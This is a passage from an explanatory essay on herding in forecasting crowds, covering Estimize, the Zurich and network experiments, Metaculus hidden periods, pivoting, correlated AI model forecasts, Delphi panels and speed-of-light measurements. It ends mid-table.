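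Da and Huang first measured how much weight people gave their own evidence. If that evidence deserves a weight $h$ and a forecaster gives it $k$, regressing her errors on her distance from the consensus gives a slope of $1 - h/k$. The slope was 0.42 for people who hadn't looked at the page, which means they gave their own evidence about 74% more weight than it deserved. For people who had looked, the slope was 0.15, which means they gave it about 18% more. The people who looked herded, but on average they still gave the consensus less weight than it deserved, so they weren't anchoring on it.

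Their forecasts were also more accurate, by about 0.7 cents a share, or 0.3 cents in comparisons between forecasts by the same person. But the consensus was less accurate when more people had looked. Da and Huang estimate that its error would be 3.8 cents larger if everyone looked than if nobody did, a difference greater than the median error of three cents. The estimate shrinks to about 0.8 cents when they measure Estimize's error relative to Wall Street's error for the same company. Much of the larger estimate is probably due to hard-to-forecast companies attracting more views.

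Da and Huang also split the forecasts for each announcement by whether the forecaster had looked at other people's forecasts. The average forecast of those who hadn't looked was more accurate 59% of the time. However, that group was usually larger, and the average of a larger group tends to be more accurate anyway. People also chose whether to look, and those with little evidence of their own may have been more eager to look.

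### Hiding the consensus at random

To get around these problems, Da and Huang ran an experiment with Estimize in the second and third quarters of 2015. When randomly chosen users opened the pages of randomly chosen companies, the site hid the Estimize consensus and all individual forecasts but still showed Wall Street's consensus. Da and Huang paired each of these blind forecasts with the one made closest in time by someone who could see the full page, and kept the 103 announcements that had at least 15 pairs. The two sets of forecasters had similar track records.

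Forecasts from people who could see the page were about 11% less spread out than blind forecasts and, individually, slightly more accurate, by about 0.2 cents. But the average of the blind forecasts was closer to the actual earnings in 62 of the 103 cases. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001, but a simple sign test gives about 0.02, which is much weaker evidence.

In a pilot with 13 companies, people made forecasts with the consensus hidden, then could revise them immediately with the full page visible. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. But hiding the consensus didn't reduce the average error, because the blind average's advantage on the ten companies added up to about 3.2 cents a share, and its shortfall on the other two, mostly on the drug company Gilead,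 added up to about the same.

Estimize found the results convincing, and since November 2015 it has hidden other people's forecasts from users at first. For the same 1,641 stocks, its consensus beat Wall Street's 57% of the time before the experiments and 64% after the switch. The gain was only about four percentage points for companies with more than 30 forecasts. Other things may also have changed, such as how experienced the users were.

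### Better forecasts, worse average

Making every forecast better on average can make the consensus worse. Suppose a company will earn 100 cents a share, and four people forecast its earnings in turn. Each person after the first gives a forecast halfway between their own estimate and the average of the forecasts so far.

| Forecaster | Own number | Average they see | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92 | none | 92 |
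| Second | 96 | 92 | 94 |
| Third | 104 | 93 | 98.5 |
| Fourth | 108 | 94.8 | 101.4 |
| **Average** | **100** | | **96.5** |

The typical individual error falls from 6 cents to 4.2, but the error of the average rises from zero to 3.5. The first person's number influences all the later forecasts, so it has 55% of the weight in the final average, compared with 12.5% for the fourth person's. The result doesn't depend on the private numbers averaging to exactly the right answer, as they do in this example. If the four people's errors are independent and equally large on average, forecasting this way cuts the expected squared error of an individual forecast by 43% and raises that of the average by 48%.

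The squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the variance of the forecasts, the same identity that explained the copier's advantage under relative Brier scores. This gives 40 − 40 = 0 if the four people forecast alone and 26.1 − 13.7 = 12.4 if they can see the average. Seeing the average reduces their individual errors, but it reduces their disagreement more, so less of the error cancels out. Da and Huang found this pattern in both the logs and the pilot.

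Some Estimize users had much more influence than others. Da and Huang ranked users with PageRank, which Google developed for web pages. A user scores highly if many people view their forecasts, particularly people with high scores themselves. When many high-ranking users had already forecast, people who looked at the page gave their own evidence even less weight. Da and Huang contradict themselves on whether influential users were more accurate, but they found that accuracy had no effect on a user's PageRank score.

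Influential users' early forecasts also predicted where the consensus would go. If one of these users went above the consensus, the consensus tended to rise later, even when the company's share price had done unusually badly that day. One such forecast predicted a further rise of only about 0.2 cents, but the drift was still predictable. When influential users had gone above the consensus on a day when the share price did badly, the final consensus was less accurate. They may have heard good news first, but that wouldn't explain the lower accuracy.

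### Less disagreement without more error

Forecasters can come to disagree less without making their average worse. In the example, suppose all four people publish their own numbers before seeing the average of 100. If each then moves halfway toward it, their new numbers are 96, 98, 102 and 104. The average is still 100, and the typical individual error has halved.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students answered each question five times and earned money for every answer close to the truth. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for two questions, everyone's individual answers for another two, and nothing for the remaining two.

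When the students could see other answers, their disagreement fell sharply and the group's error fell slightly. The error fell partly because of how Lorenz and colleagues displayed and measured the results. They showed students the ordinary average, which a few enormous guesses had inflated, but judged the group by its geometric mean, which such guesses affect much less. For the murders, the true number was 198, the average of the first guesses was 838, and their geometric mean was 174. The displayed average was far too high, but most students had guessed too low, so it pulled them in the right direction.

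If disagreement falls and the group's error stays about the same, the identity implies that the average individual error has fallen. The title of a reply by Farrell (2011), *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, makes this point.

Lorenz and colleagues also found two other worrying effects. They put each group's 12 answers in order and counted how far out from the middle they had to go before the answers on either side enclosed the truth. When students could see other answers, the truth was enclosed about one person further out on each side. The students also became more confident, although their group was no more accurate. Both effects could mislead someone who relies on the group, since closely clustered answers make the group's estimate look more certain than it is. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), responding to Farrell, wrote of "a collective tunnel vision".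 The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that visible answers make a crowd look too sure of itself, but not that they make its central estimate worse.

### Many neighbors or one leader

Seeing other people's answers can even improve the average if people who know more move less. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people say 90, 100 and 140, for an average of 110. If everyone moves halfway toward the average, the average stays at 110. But if the person at 140 moves halfway and the other two move only a tenth of the way, their answers become 92, 101 and 125, and the average falls to 106.

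In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found this pattern in groups of 40 people. Participants estimated quantities such as the number of candies in a jar or the percentage of people in a photograph wearing hats. They answered once alone and then revised twice. In 13 groups, each person saw the average answer of four others, and everyone had equal influence. In another 13 groups, one randomly chosen person saw the average answer of the other 39, who saw only that person's answer. In eight control groups, people revised without seeing anyone else's answer.

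In the groups with equal influence, the error of the average answer fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations of people's first answers. It fell in 12 of these 13 groups, while the error in the control groups hardly changed. Individual errors fell further, from 0.99 to 0.76. People who started further from the truth revised their answers more, even after Becker and colleagues adjusted for how far they were from their neighbors' average. The correlation between initial error and size of revision was only 0.25, but that can be enough to improve the average of a large group.

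In groups with a leader, whether the error fell depended on who was in the center. It fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when the central person's answer was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it was on the other side. The central person's answer was on the same side as the truth in 30 of 57 cases, about what we'd expect by chance. Choosing a leader by track record wouldn't have helped much with these tasks, because people who did well on one kind of question were barely more likely to do well on another.

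In the first revision, most participants ended up between their own answer and the one they saw, and on average they gave the visible answer a weight of 0.37. That is close to the 0.39 that Bailey and colleagues found across many advice-taking experiments, so these participants didn't follow others unusually closely. A similar amount of influence on individuals can therefore help or harm the group, depending on whose answers they see.

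### A running median for a thousand questions

In *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) tested a display much closer to a community prediction. They collected about 510,000 answers to 1,000 questions from 1,707 people. The questions covered 50 topics, from the breeds of dogs to the chances of political events. The researchers randomly assigned people to see one of four things before they answered:

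- nothing;
- the three latest answers;
- three answers from the most confident people;
- the crowd's consensus so far, which was the running median for numerical questions and the three most popular answers for multiple choice.

Showing the consensus made the crowd worse on most measures. On multiple-choice questions, the crowd's most popular answer was right 67% of the time when people saw the consensus and 72% when they saw no one else's answers. On numerical questions, Simoiu and colleagues ranked the crowd against individuals who had answered alone. The crowd beat 63% of these individuals when its members saw the consensus and 66% when they saw no one else's answers. The other two displays made no clear difference to the crowd's rank.

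The harm seems to come from poor early answers. The first three people to answer a question saw no one else's answers, so their accuracy was partly luck. If they did badly, the crowd that saw the consensus didn't recover, while the crowds that saw the latest or most confident answers did. People who saw the consensus also saw how many answers it was based on, so they should have been wary when it was based on only a handful.

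The numerical results are mixed. Seeing the consensus worsened the crowd's rank but improved its average relative error, which was 0.19, compared with 0.22 for the crowd that saw nothing. A few very large misses can dominate an average error but have little effect on an average rank, so showing the median may have prevented some large mistakes while causing more small ones. It isn't obvious which measure is more relevant to probability forecasts.

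### Why the experiments disagree

The timing probably explains much of the disagreement. Becker's participants and the Zurich students all answered alone first, then saw averages of answers others had given at the same time, so no mistake got extra weight for being early. People on Estimize before the switch and in Simoiu's experiment arrived one by one and could see others' answers before giving their own, so much of what they knew may never have reached the aggregate.

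It also matters whose answers people see. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralization the key network property that governs the wisdom of crowds. A community prediction is somewhere between Becker's two designs, because everyone sees the same number, as in the groups with a leader, but many people contribute to it. Early on, when the number depends on only a few people, it is closer to the design with a leader.

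How quickly a display recovers from bad early answers also depends on which answers it includes. A running median of all the answers recovers slowly because it keeps the early ones, while a display of the three latest answers soon drops them. The community prediction on Metaculus gives recent forecasts extra weight, so it should recover faster than a plain running median, unless the new forecasters have copied the old number.

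The type of question can also change the result. When most people guess too low and a few guess far too high, showing the average can help by pulling most people up, as it did in Zurich. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people and concluded that the effect of social influence depends on the combination of the network and the distribution of first answers. In Becker's results, groups that estimated percentages improved about three times as much as groups that estimated quantities. Guesses of quantities are usually lopsided in this way, so lopsided guesses can't be the whole explanation for those results.

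The Estimize study is the most relevant of these to forecasting platforms, because its users forecast real events and could find evidence that others lacked. It suggests that showing the consensus early harms the aggregate, though probably not much. The laboratory questions mostly had fixed answers, and no news arrived while people were revising, so those experiments can test whether visible answers make an aggregate less accurate, but not whether they make it slow to respond to events.

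### Asking before and after

A platform can inform its users and still collect independent forecasts if it asks for a forecast, shows the community prediction, and then lets people revise. The first forecast is close to an independent impression, and the revised one is an all-things-considered view. If the platform keeps both, it can test which makes the better aggregate over many resolved questions. It can also compare how far people move toward the crowd with how far they should have moved.

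In the Estimize pilot, an early example, people moved about 53% of the way from their blind forecast to the consensus once they could see it. This is further than people typically move toward advice in advice-taking experiments, but the sample of 104 forecasts may consist mainly of people who chose to revise.

Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, propose improving a group's estimate by taking into account how much each person resists the influence of others. This fits Becker's finding that people with larger errors revise their estimates more. But some people on forecasting platforms may resist out of stubbornness, so a platform should check whether resistance is linked to accuracy before relying on it.

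Asking people for a forecast before showing them the crowd's has limits. Someone who returns to update a forecast has usually seen the crowd's already, so only their first forecast on a question can be fully blind. People may also put less effort into a first answer that they know they can change.

### Using guesses about other people

Hiding the crowd's forecasts doesn't stop an average from giving too much weight to information that everyone shares. In the earlier example, nine economists each gave equal weight to a shared expectation of 2% growth and their own private analysis. The private analyses averaged 4%, so the forecasts averaged 3%, although the combined evidence supported 3.8%.

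Asa Palley and Jack Soll devised a correction that they call *pivoting*. It asks each person for a forecast and for a guess of the average forecast that the others will give. Consider an economist whose own analysis says 4% and whose forecast is therefore 3%. She knows that the others have also seen the 2%. She doesn't know what their analyses say, but her best guess is that they point to 3% on average, because that is what she expects growth to be. She therefore guesses that the others' forecasts will average

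$$\frac{2\% + 3\%}{2} = 2.5\%.$$

Across the nine economists, the forecasts average 3% and the guesses average 2.5%. The guesses are closer to the shared 2% because each economist knows what the others share with her but not what they know privately. The gap therefore shows which way the shared information is pulling the forecasts. The simplest form of pivoting moves the average forecast away from the average guess by the size of that gap. If $\bar x$ is the average forecast and $\bar g$ the average guess, the corrected forecast is

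$$\bar x + (\bar x - \bar g) = 3\% + 0.5\% = 3.5\%.$$

This removes more than half of the error without anyone telling the platform what the shared information was. In this idealized case, the platform can use the answers to go further. An economist whose forecast is one point higher than a colleague's will guess half a point higher for the others, so the platform can infer that everyone gives their own analysis a weight of 0.5. Dividing the gap of 0.5 points by 0.5 gives one point, so the private analyses must average 4%. The shared expectation must then be 2%, and if the platform also knows that the ten pieces of evidence are equally precise, it can work out the 3.8%.

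In practice, people who assume that others think as they do will guess a number close to their own forecast, which makes the correction too small. The simple formula can also give an impossible probability, such as 105% when the average forecast is 80% and the average guess is 55%. A platform has to ask for the guesses before it shows the community prediction, because afterwards people can copy it.

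## Tests for herding on forecasting platforms, among people and AI models

Researchers can control who sees other people's answers in an experiment, but on a working platform everyone usually sees the same number at the same time. People who study platforms have therefore mostly had to look for signs of herding in past forecasts.

### What a Metaculus user sees, and when

Metaculus hides the community prediction at first, partly to keep early forecasts from biasing later ones. Another reason, according to its *Scores FAQ*, is that people could otherwise get decent scores just by copying. Some tournaments reward people for keeping a forecast in place throughout a question's life, and the hidden period can count for half or even all of that reward, however short the period is.

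Metaculus (2022) calculated that a bot that copied the community prediction on every question would have won one of its tournaments and taken about 15% of the prize money. The tournament paid people roughly in proportion to $e^s$, where $s$ is the sum of how far they beat the median on each question, measured on a logarithmic scale. The bot's $s$ is zero because it always matches the median, while most people's is negative because the median beats most forecasters. Ten friends each running the bot would almost certainly have taken most of the money.

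Metaculus added hidden periods to its tournaments in November 2021 to prevent this. A bot could still enter 50% until the community prediction appeared and then copy it, but Metaculus estimated from two tournaments that hiding the prediction for 20–30% of each question's lifetime would have put that bot in the bottom half of the rankings. Metaculus shows the prediction the rest of the time because it also wants to give the public accurate forecasts.

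Once the hidden period ends, users share other information besides the median. Metaculus shows them news articles chosen by a machine-learning model. On questions with long comment threads, it also uses GPT-4, an AI model, to summarize the comments, recent forecasts and current community prediction. The articles and summaries give users further reasons to revise together, even if nobody follows the median.

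The end of the hidden period would make a good test of herding. Little news usually arrives in the few hours around it, so if new forecasts suddenly cluster near the median once people can see it, the median is the likely cause. Metaculus already calculates "spot" scores from the forecasts in place when it reveals the community prediction, so it has a record of what people thought beforehand. However, people who intend to copy may wait for the number to appear. None of the tests below uses this moment, which makes them all weaker.

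### Looking for momentum

The blogger who took up Scott Alexander's complaint about steadily falling forecasts also tested it on about 1,000 yes-or-no Metaculus questions. On the day after a rise, the community prediction fell slightly on average, which is the opposite of momentum.

The likely reason is noise, which can hide momentum. Questions with more forecasters should be less noisy, and they did show higher correlations between one day's change and the next, perhaps around 0.1 for the most popular questions. But the blogger estimated that figure by eye from a chart, and still wasn't convinced there was any momentum after trying intervals of several days.

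A correlation of 0.1 would be of little use for predicting the forecast, since a rise of 5 points would imply a further rise of only half a point. Its implications for the crowd are much less clear, because they depend on the amount of noise. In the earlier model of a slow aggregate, a correlation of 0.1 means that the crowd closes 90% of the gap between its forecast and the evidence each day if there is no noise, but only 25% if the noise is typically about three quarters as large as the underlying revisions.

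Correlations also give large changes far more weight than small ones. Suppose the forecast on one question falls by a point a day for twenty days. This gives 19 pairs of successive changes, each with a product of 1. On another question, the forecast jumps ten points and falls back the next day, which gives a product of −100. That single blip cancels out five steady declines of the kind Alexander noticed. A weighted median can be jumpy, so blips like this may be fairly common.

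The comparison between popular and unpopular questions also has a problem, because popular questions may attract a different kind of news. Even clear momentum wouldn't have shown that people were copying each other. I think the test is reasonable evidence that nobody could have predicted much of the next day's change from the last change, but it provides little evidence about how many people herd.

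### Looking for a narrowing crowd

A volunteer for Rethink Priorities, a research organization, looked for herding while studying whether more forecasters make the community prediction more accurate. The study covered only the first quarter of the life of 626 resolved yes-or-no questions that lasted less than a year. On average, questions with twice as many forecasters had a Brier score about 0.012 lower (better), though the true difference could have been zero. Most of the improvement seemed to come from the first ten or so forecasters.

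Herding could explain this, but many questions may also be easy enough for ten people to answer well. The volunteer therefore checked whether the median stabilized as people joined, and whether the forecasts clustered more closely around it.

The median forecast shifted by an average of 11.6 points as the number of forecasters went from two to four, then by 9.4, 7.2 and 7.4 points over the next three doublings. If each doubling had only added more people of the same kind, working alone from the same evidence, the shifts should have shrunk by about 30% each time, to roughly 8, 6 and 4 points. Copying would have made them shrink even faster. This is decent evidence against heavy copying, but it isn't conclusive, because news that arrived in the meantime would also have moved the median and could have hidden some copying.

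The forecasts didn't bunch together either. The middle half of them spanned 22 points with four forecasters and 21 with 32. This check could have missed copying that began early and continued at a steady rate. Suppose people's own views are spread evenly between 20% and 60%, so that the middle half spans 20 points. If four in ten forecasters copy the median instead, the middle half spans only about 7 points. That width is about the same with 30 forecasters as with 300, so the range wouldn't narrow as more people joined.

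The one sign of copying was that Metaculus users favored the median even when it wasn't a multiple of five. They strongly prefer multiples of five, which could explain many forecasts at a median of 40%, but many forecasts at a median of exactly 37% are hard to explain unless some people copied it. So some users probably do copy, though there don't seem to be enough of them to visibly narrow the spread of forecasts as the crowd grows.

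### Removing one forecaster at a time

An employee of Metaculus recalculated the community prediction without each user in turn, to see how much that person had improved or worsened it. More than 90% of individual contributions changed the Brier score by less than 2%. The average contribution improved the prediction slightly, but the average user made it slightly worse, which means that most of the improvement came from people who forecast on many questions.

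People who entered almost exactly the current community prediction caused some of the larger effects, sometimes changing the score by more than 10%. Copying the median doesn't move it at first, but can make it slower to move later, as Sempere and Lawsen predicted. This helps if the later movement is a mistake and hurts otherwise, and the analysis found large effects in both directions.

Forecasts that were closer to 0% or 100% than the community prediction tended to improve it, while more cautious ones tended to make it worse. This is what we'd expect if forecasters have separate clues that all point the same way. Users also seemed to forecast closer to the community prediction as they gained experience. They may have learned to follow it, or they may have become better forecasters whose own views were closer to a good crowd's.

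The main weakness of this method is that it leaves everyone else's forecasts unchanged. In the earlier example of four people forecasting a company's earnings in turn, the first person's number had 55% of the weight in the final average. Deleting her forecast would remove only the 25% she contributed directly. The other 30% would remain in the forecasts of the people she influenced. The method therefore misses most of the harm that an influential early mistake can do. The analysis was also exploratory and included no statistical tests.

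### Teams that share their reasons

The best evidence that contact between forecasters can help comes from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency from 2011. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to work alone and others to online teams, where members could see each other's forecasts and discuss their reasons. Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, reports that teams were about 23% more accurate than people working alone. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the teams did better because they attracted better forecasters.

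This is compatible with the Estimize experiment, where individual forecasts were more accurate but their average was less accurate. Team members also exchanged evidence and arguments, so they could notice when two people were relying on the same article. And the project had many teams, so if discussion led one team into a mistake, the others probably didn't make the same one, whereas a community prediction exposes the whole crowd to the same influence.

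The project's data also help distinguish small updates from slow ones. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues found that its most accurate forecasters updated often and in small steps, while less accurate ones tended to repeat their first forecast or make rare, large changes. Small steps are a mistake only when the news is big. If the evidence justifies raising a forecast by one point a day for a month, someone who does so each day keeps up, while someone who waits until the end and then moves 30 points has been wrong by about 15 points on average.

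This fits the excess movement that Augenblick and Rabin found in forecasts from the same project. People who make small changes may do well partly because they don't overreact to minor news. But people who keep moving their forecast toward their team's median would also update often and in small steps, so some of the accuracy of frequent, small updaters may have come from their teammates.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

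If many forecasters ask the same AI model before answering, they all share a source, much as they do when they see a community prediction. Asking several models would help only if the models make different mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested this by having GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each give a probability for 568 resolved Metaculus questions. Their Brier scores were between 0.16 and 0.18, compared with 0.084 for the community prediction, and all three tended to overestimate how likely events were, by about 11 points on average.

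The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. It was 0.78 after excluding 154 questions that all three models got right with such confidence that the answers were probably in their training data. Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters and concludes that the three models are effectively "a single oracle with noise".

That conclusion is too strong, because the errors would be correlated even if the models had nothing in common. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and both models' errors on a question contain the same outcome. Suppose two people pick random numbers between 0% and 100%, independently of each other, on questions where half of the events happen. If $p$ is a forecast and $y$ the outcome, the correlation between their errors is

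$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y)}{\operatorname{Var}(y)+\operatorname{Var}(p)} = \frac{1/4}{1/4+1/12} = 0.75.$$

The models did much better than random numbers, which lowers this baseline. Two models might average 70% on events that happen and 30% on events that don't, with Brier scores of 0.18. Even if their forecasts have nothing else in common, their errors have a correlation of 0.5. So the 0.77 probably does reflect some shared mistakes, but a good part of it would be there without them. Comparing the models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't would remove the problem. The comparison with people is also unreliable unless researchers calculated the human figures in the same way.

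Spiro estimates that consulting all three models is worth about as much as consulting 1.3 independent ones. The usual formula for $k$ forecasters with correlation $r$, $k/(1+(k-1)r)$, gives 1.2. But some of the models' shared error comes from uncertainty about the future, which consulting more forecasters could not remove.

The models in this study are now several generations old. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 254 questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. Combining the models' forecasts with weights learned from past questions gave more accurate forecasts than any single model, the simple mean or the median. That wouldn't have worked if the models had been interchangeable. But the group included several small models that run on a personal computer, so it was more varied than the few leading models that most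 people would consult.

### Has the crowd moved toward the models?

Spiro also looked for signs that AI models had influenced the Metaculus community after the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Spiro used 179 questions that were open before and after that date. For each question, Spiro measured how far the community prediction moved between the end of October 2022 and the start of February 2023, and whether it moved toward the forecast the models later gave.

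The community prediction did tend to move toward the models' forecast, with a correlation of 0.20. But the crowd and the models could both have been moving toward the truth, so Spiro used a regression to adjust for each question's outcome. After the adjustment, the community prediction moved about 2.3% of the way toward the models' forecast, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.36; 95% confidence interval −2.7% to 7.3%). If the crowd was at 20% and the models were at 60%, the interval for the models' effect on the crowd would run from a decrease of about one percentage point to an increase of almost three.

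The study had little chance of detecting an effect as small as 2.3%. Spiro puts its power at 23%, meaning that about one such study in four would find a true effect of that size. That figure assumes a one-sided test, which looks for movement in only one direction, but the reported p-value is two-sided. A two-sided test would have a power of about 15%. Spiro suggests that 500 questions would be enough to detect the effect reliably, but I calculate that it would take about 1,300.

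Even with more questions, the study's timing would be a problem. The second measurement came about two months after ChatGPT's release, when most forecasters had barely had time to start using it. Nobody could have consulted the models in the study, which came out later and may have been trained on news that the crowd was reading that winter. If so, even a clear result wouldn't have shown that the crowd was following AI. We can conclude that AI models didn't have a large effect on Metaculus in early 2023, but this is weak evidence about their effect now.

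In a third test, Spiro compared the topics on which people and models were most biased. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns were similar (r = 0.87), so Spiro suggests that the models learned people's biases from what people had written. Afterward the similarity disappeared (r = −0.28). But there were only five topics, some with fewer than ten questions after ChatGPT, and chance could easily have produced the change. Here too, shared outcomes could make the two patterns look alike. If unusually few of the technology events happened, both the crowd and the models will look too optimistic about technology.

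Even a small pull toward a model's forecast could matter in a large crowd. Suppose 30% of forecasters consult the same model and give its number a weight of 0.4. If the model is 11 points too high and people's own estimates are right on average, the mean forecast will be 1.3 points too high. With a hundred forecasters whose own errors are independent and typically 20 points, this bias would be hard to notice, because chance produces an error of about two points in the mean. With ten thousand forecasters, chance produces an error of only 0.2 points, much less than the bias from the model.

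A shared model could also cause correlated revisions when there is no news. In the same example, suppose the company replaces its model with a version that gives answers 15 points lower. As people consult the new version, the mean forecast falls by 1.8 points. Anyone who had tried the new version first could have predicted the fall.

### Models that have read the crowd's forecasts

Human forecasts can also influence models. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that models can find these forecasts through a search engine, or may have seen them in training. Their example is a Manifold question about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasons since May 2023. A model that answers such a question well might have worked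 out the answer or just be repeating the market price.

Copying makes some comparisons between models and people circular. ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting, uses the human crowd's forecast as its standard on questions that haven't resolved yet. Paleka and colleagues note that a system could match this standard by looking up the crowd's number. They propose instead measuring how much a model improves on the crowd's forecast. A model could then see that forecast openly but would get no credit for repeating it.

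Tests of how models respond to news can have a similar problem. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) uses Metaculus questions with at least 100 forecasts and takes the community prediction as its reference. If news justifies a move from 10% to 30% but the community prediction has only reached 15%, a model that correctly moves to 30% will appear to have overreacted, and a model that copies the crowd's 15% will appear to have updated by the right amount.

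Researchers often try to avoid leaked answers by using only questions that resolved after a model's training data ends. This makes a large difference to measured accuracy. In Douven's full set of questions, the large commercial models appeared 35.8% better than the small ones, but the gap was only 8.9% on the 94 questions that resolved after September 1, 2025, whose answers none of the models should have known.

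But a question that resolves after the training data ends may have opened long before, as the Math Olympiad question did, so the model may have seen years of human forecasts on it. The stated end dates aren't fully reliable either. Paleka and colleagues told GPT-4o that its knowledge ran to November 2023, a month past its official end date, and it gave the correct day of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. They say it could have guessed, but they recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated date. The newest models in Douven's study had training data up to August 2025, which left almost no gap.

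Still, Douven's results suggest that the models weren't copying the market very successfully. They had no access to search, and they were much less accurate than the market even when Douven used its price from the date each model's training data ended. A model that had memorized those prices and repeated them should have been about as accurate as the market.

### Showing models other forecasts

In 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues compared the median forecast of 12 AI models with that of 925 people on 31 questions from a forecasting tournament. They found no detectable difference in accuracy, but with so few questions they could have missed a fairly large one. They then showed the human median to two of the models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, and let them revise their forecasts. The revisions made the models 17–28% more accurate, but averaging their original forecasts with the human median would have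 improved accuracy more. Students in Yaniv's advice-taking experiments also benefited from the number they saw without making the best use of it. Both models are now very old, and newer ones may handle this better.

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, showed models each other's forecasts instead. They used 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI systems and put the models in groups of three. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others had three copies of the same model. Each model made a forecast alone, read all three forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and then revised its own. In some groups all three models got the same background information, and in others each got a different part of it.

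The table gives the log loss of each group's median forecast. Log loss measures error using the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, and lower values are better.

| Models in the group | Background information | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
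| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Seeing each other's forecasts and reasoning made groups of different models about 4% more accurate, but didn't help groups of identical models. The evidence is fairly weak, because only one of the four results is statistically significant, and it wouldn't be after a standard correction for running four tests. It also isn't clear whether seeing the forecasts without the reasoning would have helped.

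Schneider and Schramm expected groups whose members had different information to benefit most, but they didn't find this, probably because the background information was of little use. Models that received it were initially no more accurate than models that received none. Groups of different models may instead have benefited because the models caught flaws in each other's reasoning. Three copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake, so a copy learns very little from seeing the two others agree with it. If it treats their agreement as independent confirmation, it will become too confident, like Eyster and Rabin's naive forecasters. Groups of identical models did get slightly worse after the exchange, but the change was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

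## Expert panels: convergence, persistent ranges and persistent disagreement

Human experts were exchanging forecasts and revising them long before anyone tried this with AI models. In the 1950s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the *Delphi method* so that experts could learn from each other without deferring to whoever was most senior or talked the most. It usually works like this:

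1. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone.
2. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, often the median and the range that covers the middle half. Some versions add the reasons given by people far from the median.
3. The experts revise their answers, and the facilitator repeats the process until the answers settle down. The median of the last round is the group's forecast.

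Because the experts never meet, the facilitator is responsible for passing on important information, as OTexts' *The Delphi method* points out. If the summary contains only a median, an expert who has found a serious flaw in the majority's reasoning can't tell the other experts about it.

Experts' answers usually converge from one round to the next, but they can do so for good or bad reasons. Suppose five experts put the chance of an event at 20%, 25%, 30%, 50% and 60%. In one panel, the two highest forecasters give good reasons for their numbers, and the other three move up to 35%, 40% and 45%. The median rises from 30% to 45%, and the range shrinks from 40 points to 25. In another panel, everyone sees only the median and moves halfway toward it. The median stays at 30%, and the range shrinks to 20 points. The second panel ends up in closer agreement even though its members have exchanged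 no evidence. Experts who disagree with the majority may also drop out between rounds, which narrows the range without anyone changing their mind.

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed studies that checked Delphi groups' answers against the correct ones. Delphi groups were more accurate than simple averages of people who didn't interact in twelve studies, did worse in two and did equally well in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, did worse in one and did equally well in two. If neither method were better, a result at least as lopsided as twelve to two would occur about 1% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as five to one about 22% of the time. Rowe and Wright found that Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured ways of running a group.

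There is fairly good evidence that Delphi beats an average of first answers, perhaps because people who know less tend to move more, as Becker and colleagues found in their networks. But Rowe and Wright (2001) warn that laboratory studies often use simplified versions of the method, with different kinds of panelists and feedback, so it isn't clear how far the laboratory results generalize. Sackman was harsher in *Delphi Critique*, calling the outcome "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". The accuracy results suggest this is too sweeping, though it may be true of panels that see only a median.

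### Agreement on the wrong number

Physicists measuring a constant know what others have published, even though they don't usually work as a panel, and later measurements eventually show who was right. *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) compared past measurements with later values and found that physicists had consistently understated their errors. According to Robin Hanson's summary on Overcoming Bias, the 98% intervals missed the later value for 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties, when only 2% should have. In seven other sets of measurements, the figure ranged from 7% to 57%.

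Overconfidence doesn't show that the physicists were influencing each other. The better evidence is that their results sometimes agreed too closely. Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*, traces this in measurements of the speed of light, which is now fixed at 299,792.458 km/s:

| Measurement | Result (km/s) | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 | ±6 |
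| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 | ±15 |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 | ±10 |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 | ±14 |
| Essen, 1947 | 299,793 | ±9 |
| Aslakson, 1949 | 299,792.4 | ±2.4 |
| Bergstrand, 1950 | 299,792.7 | ±0.25 |

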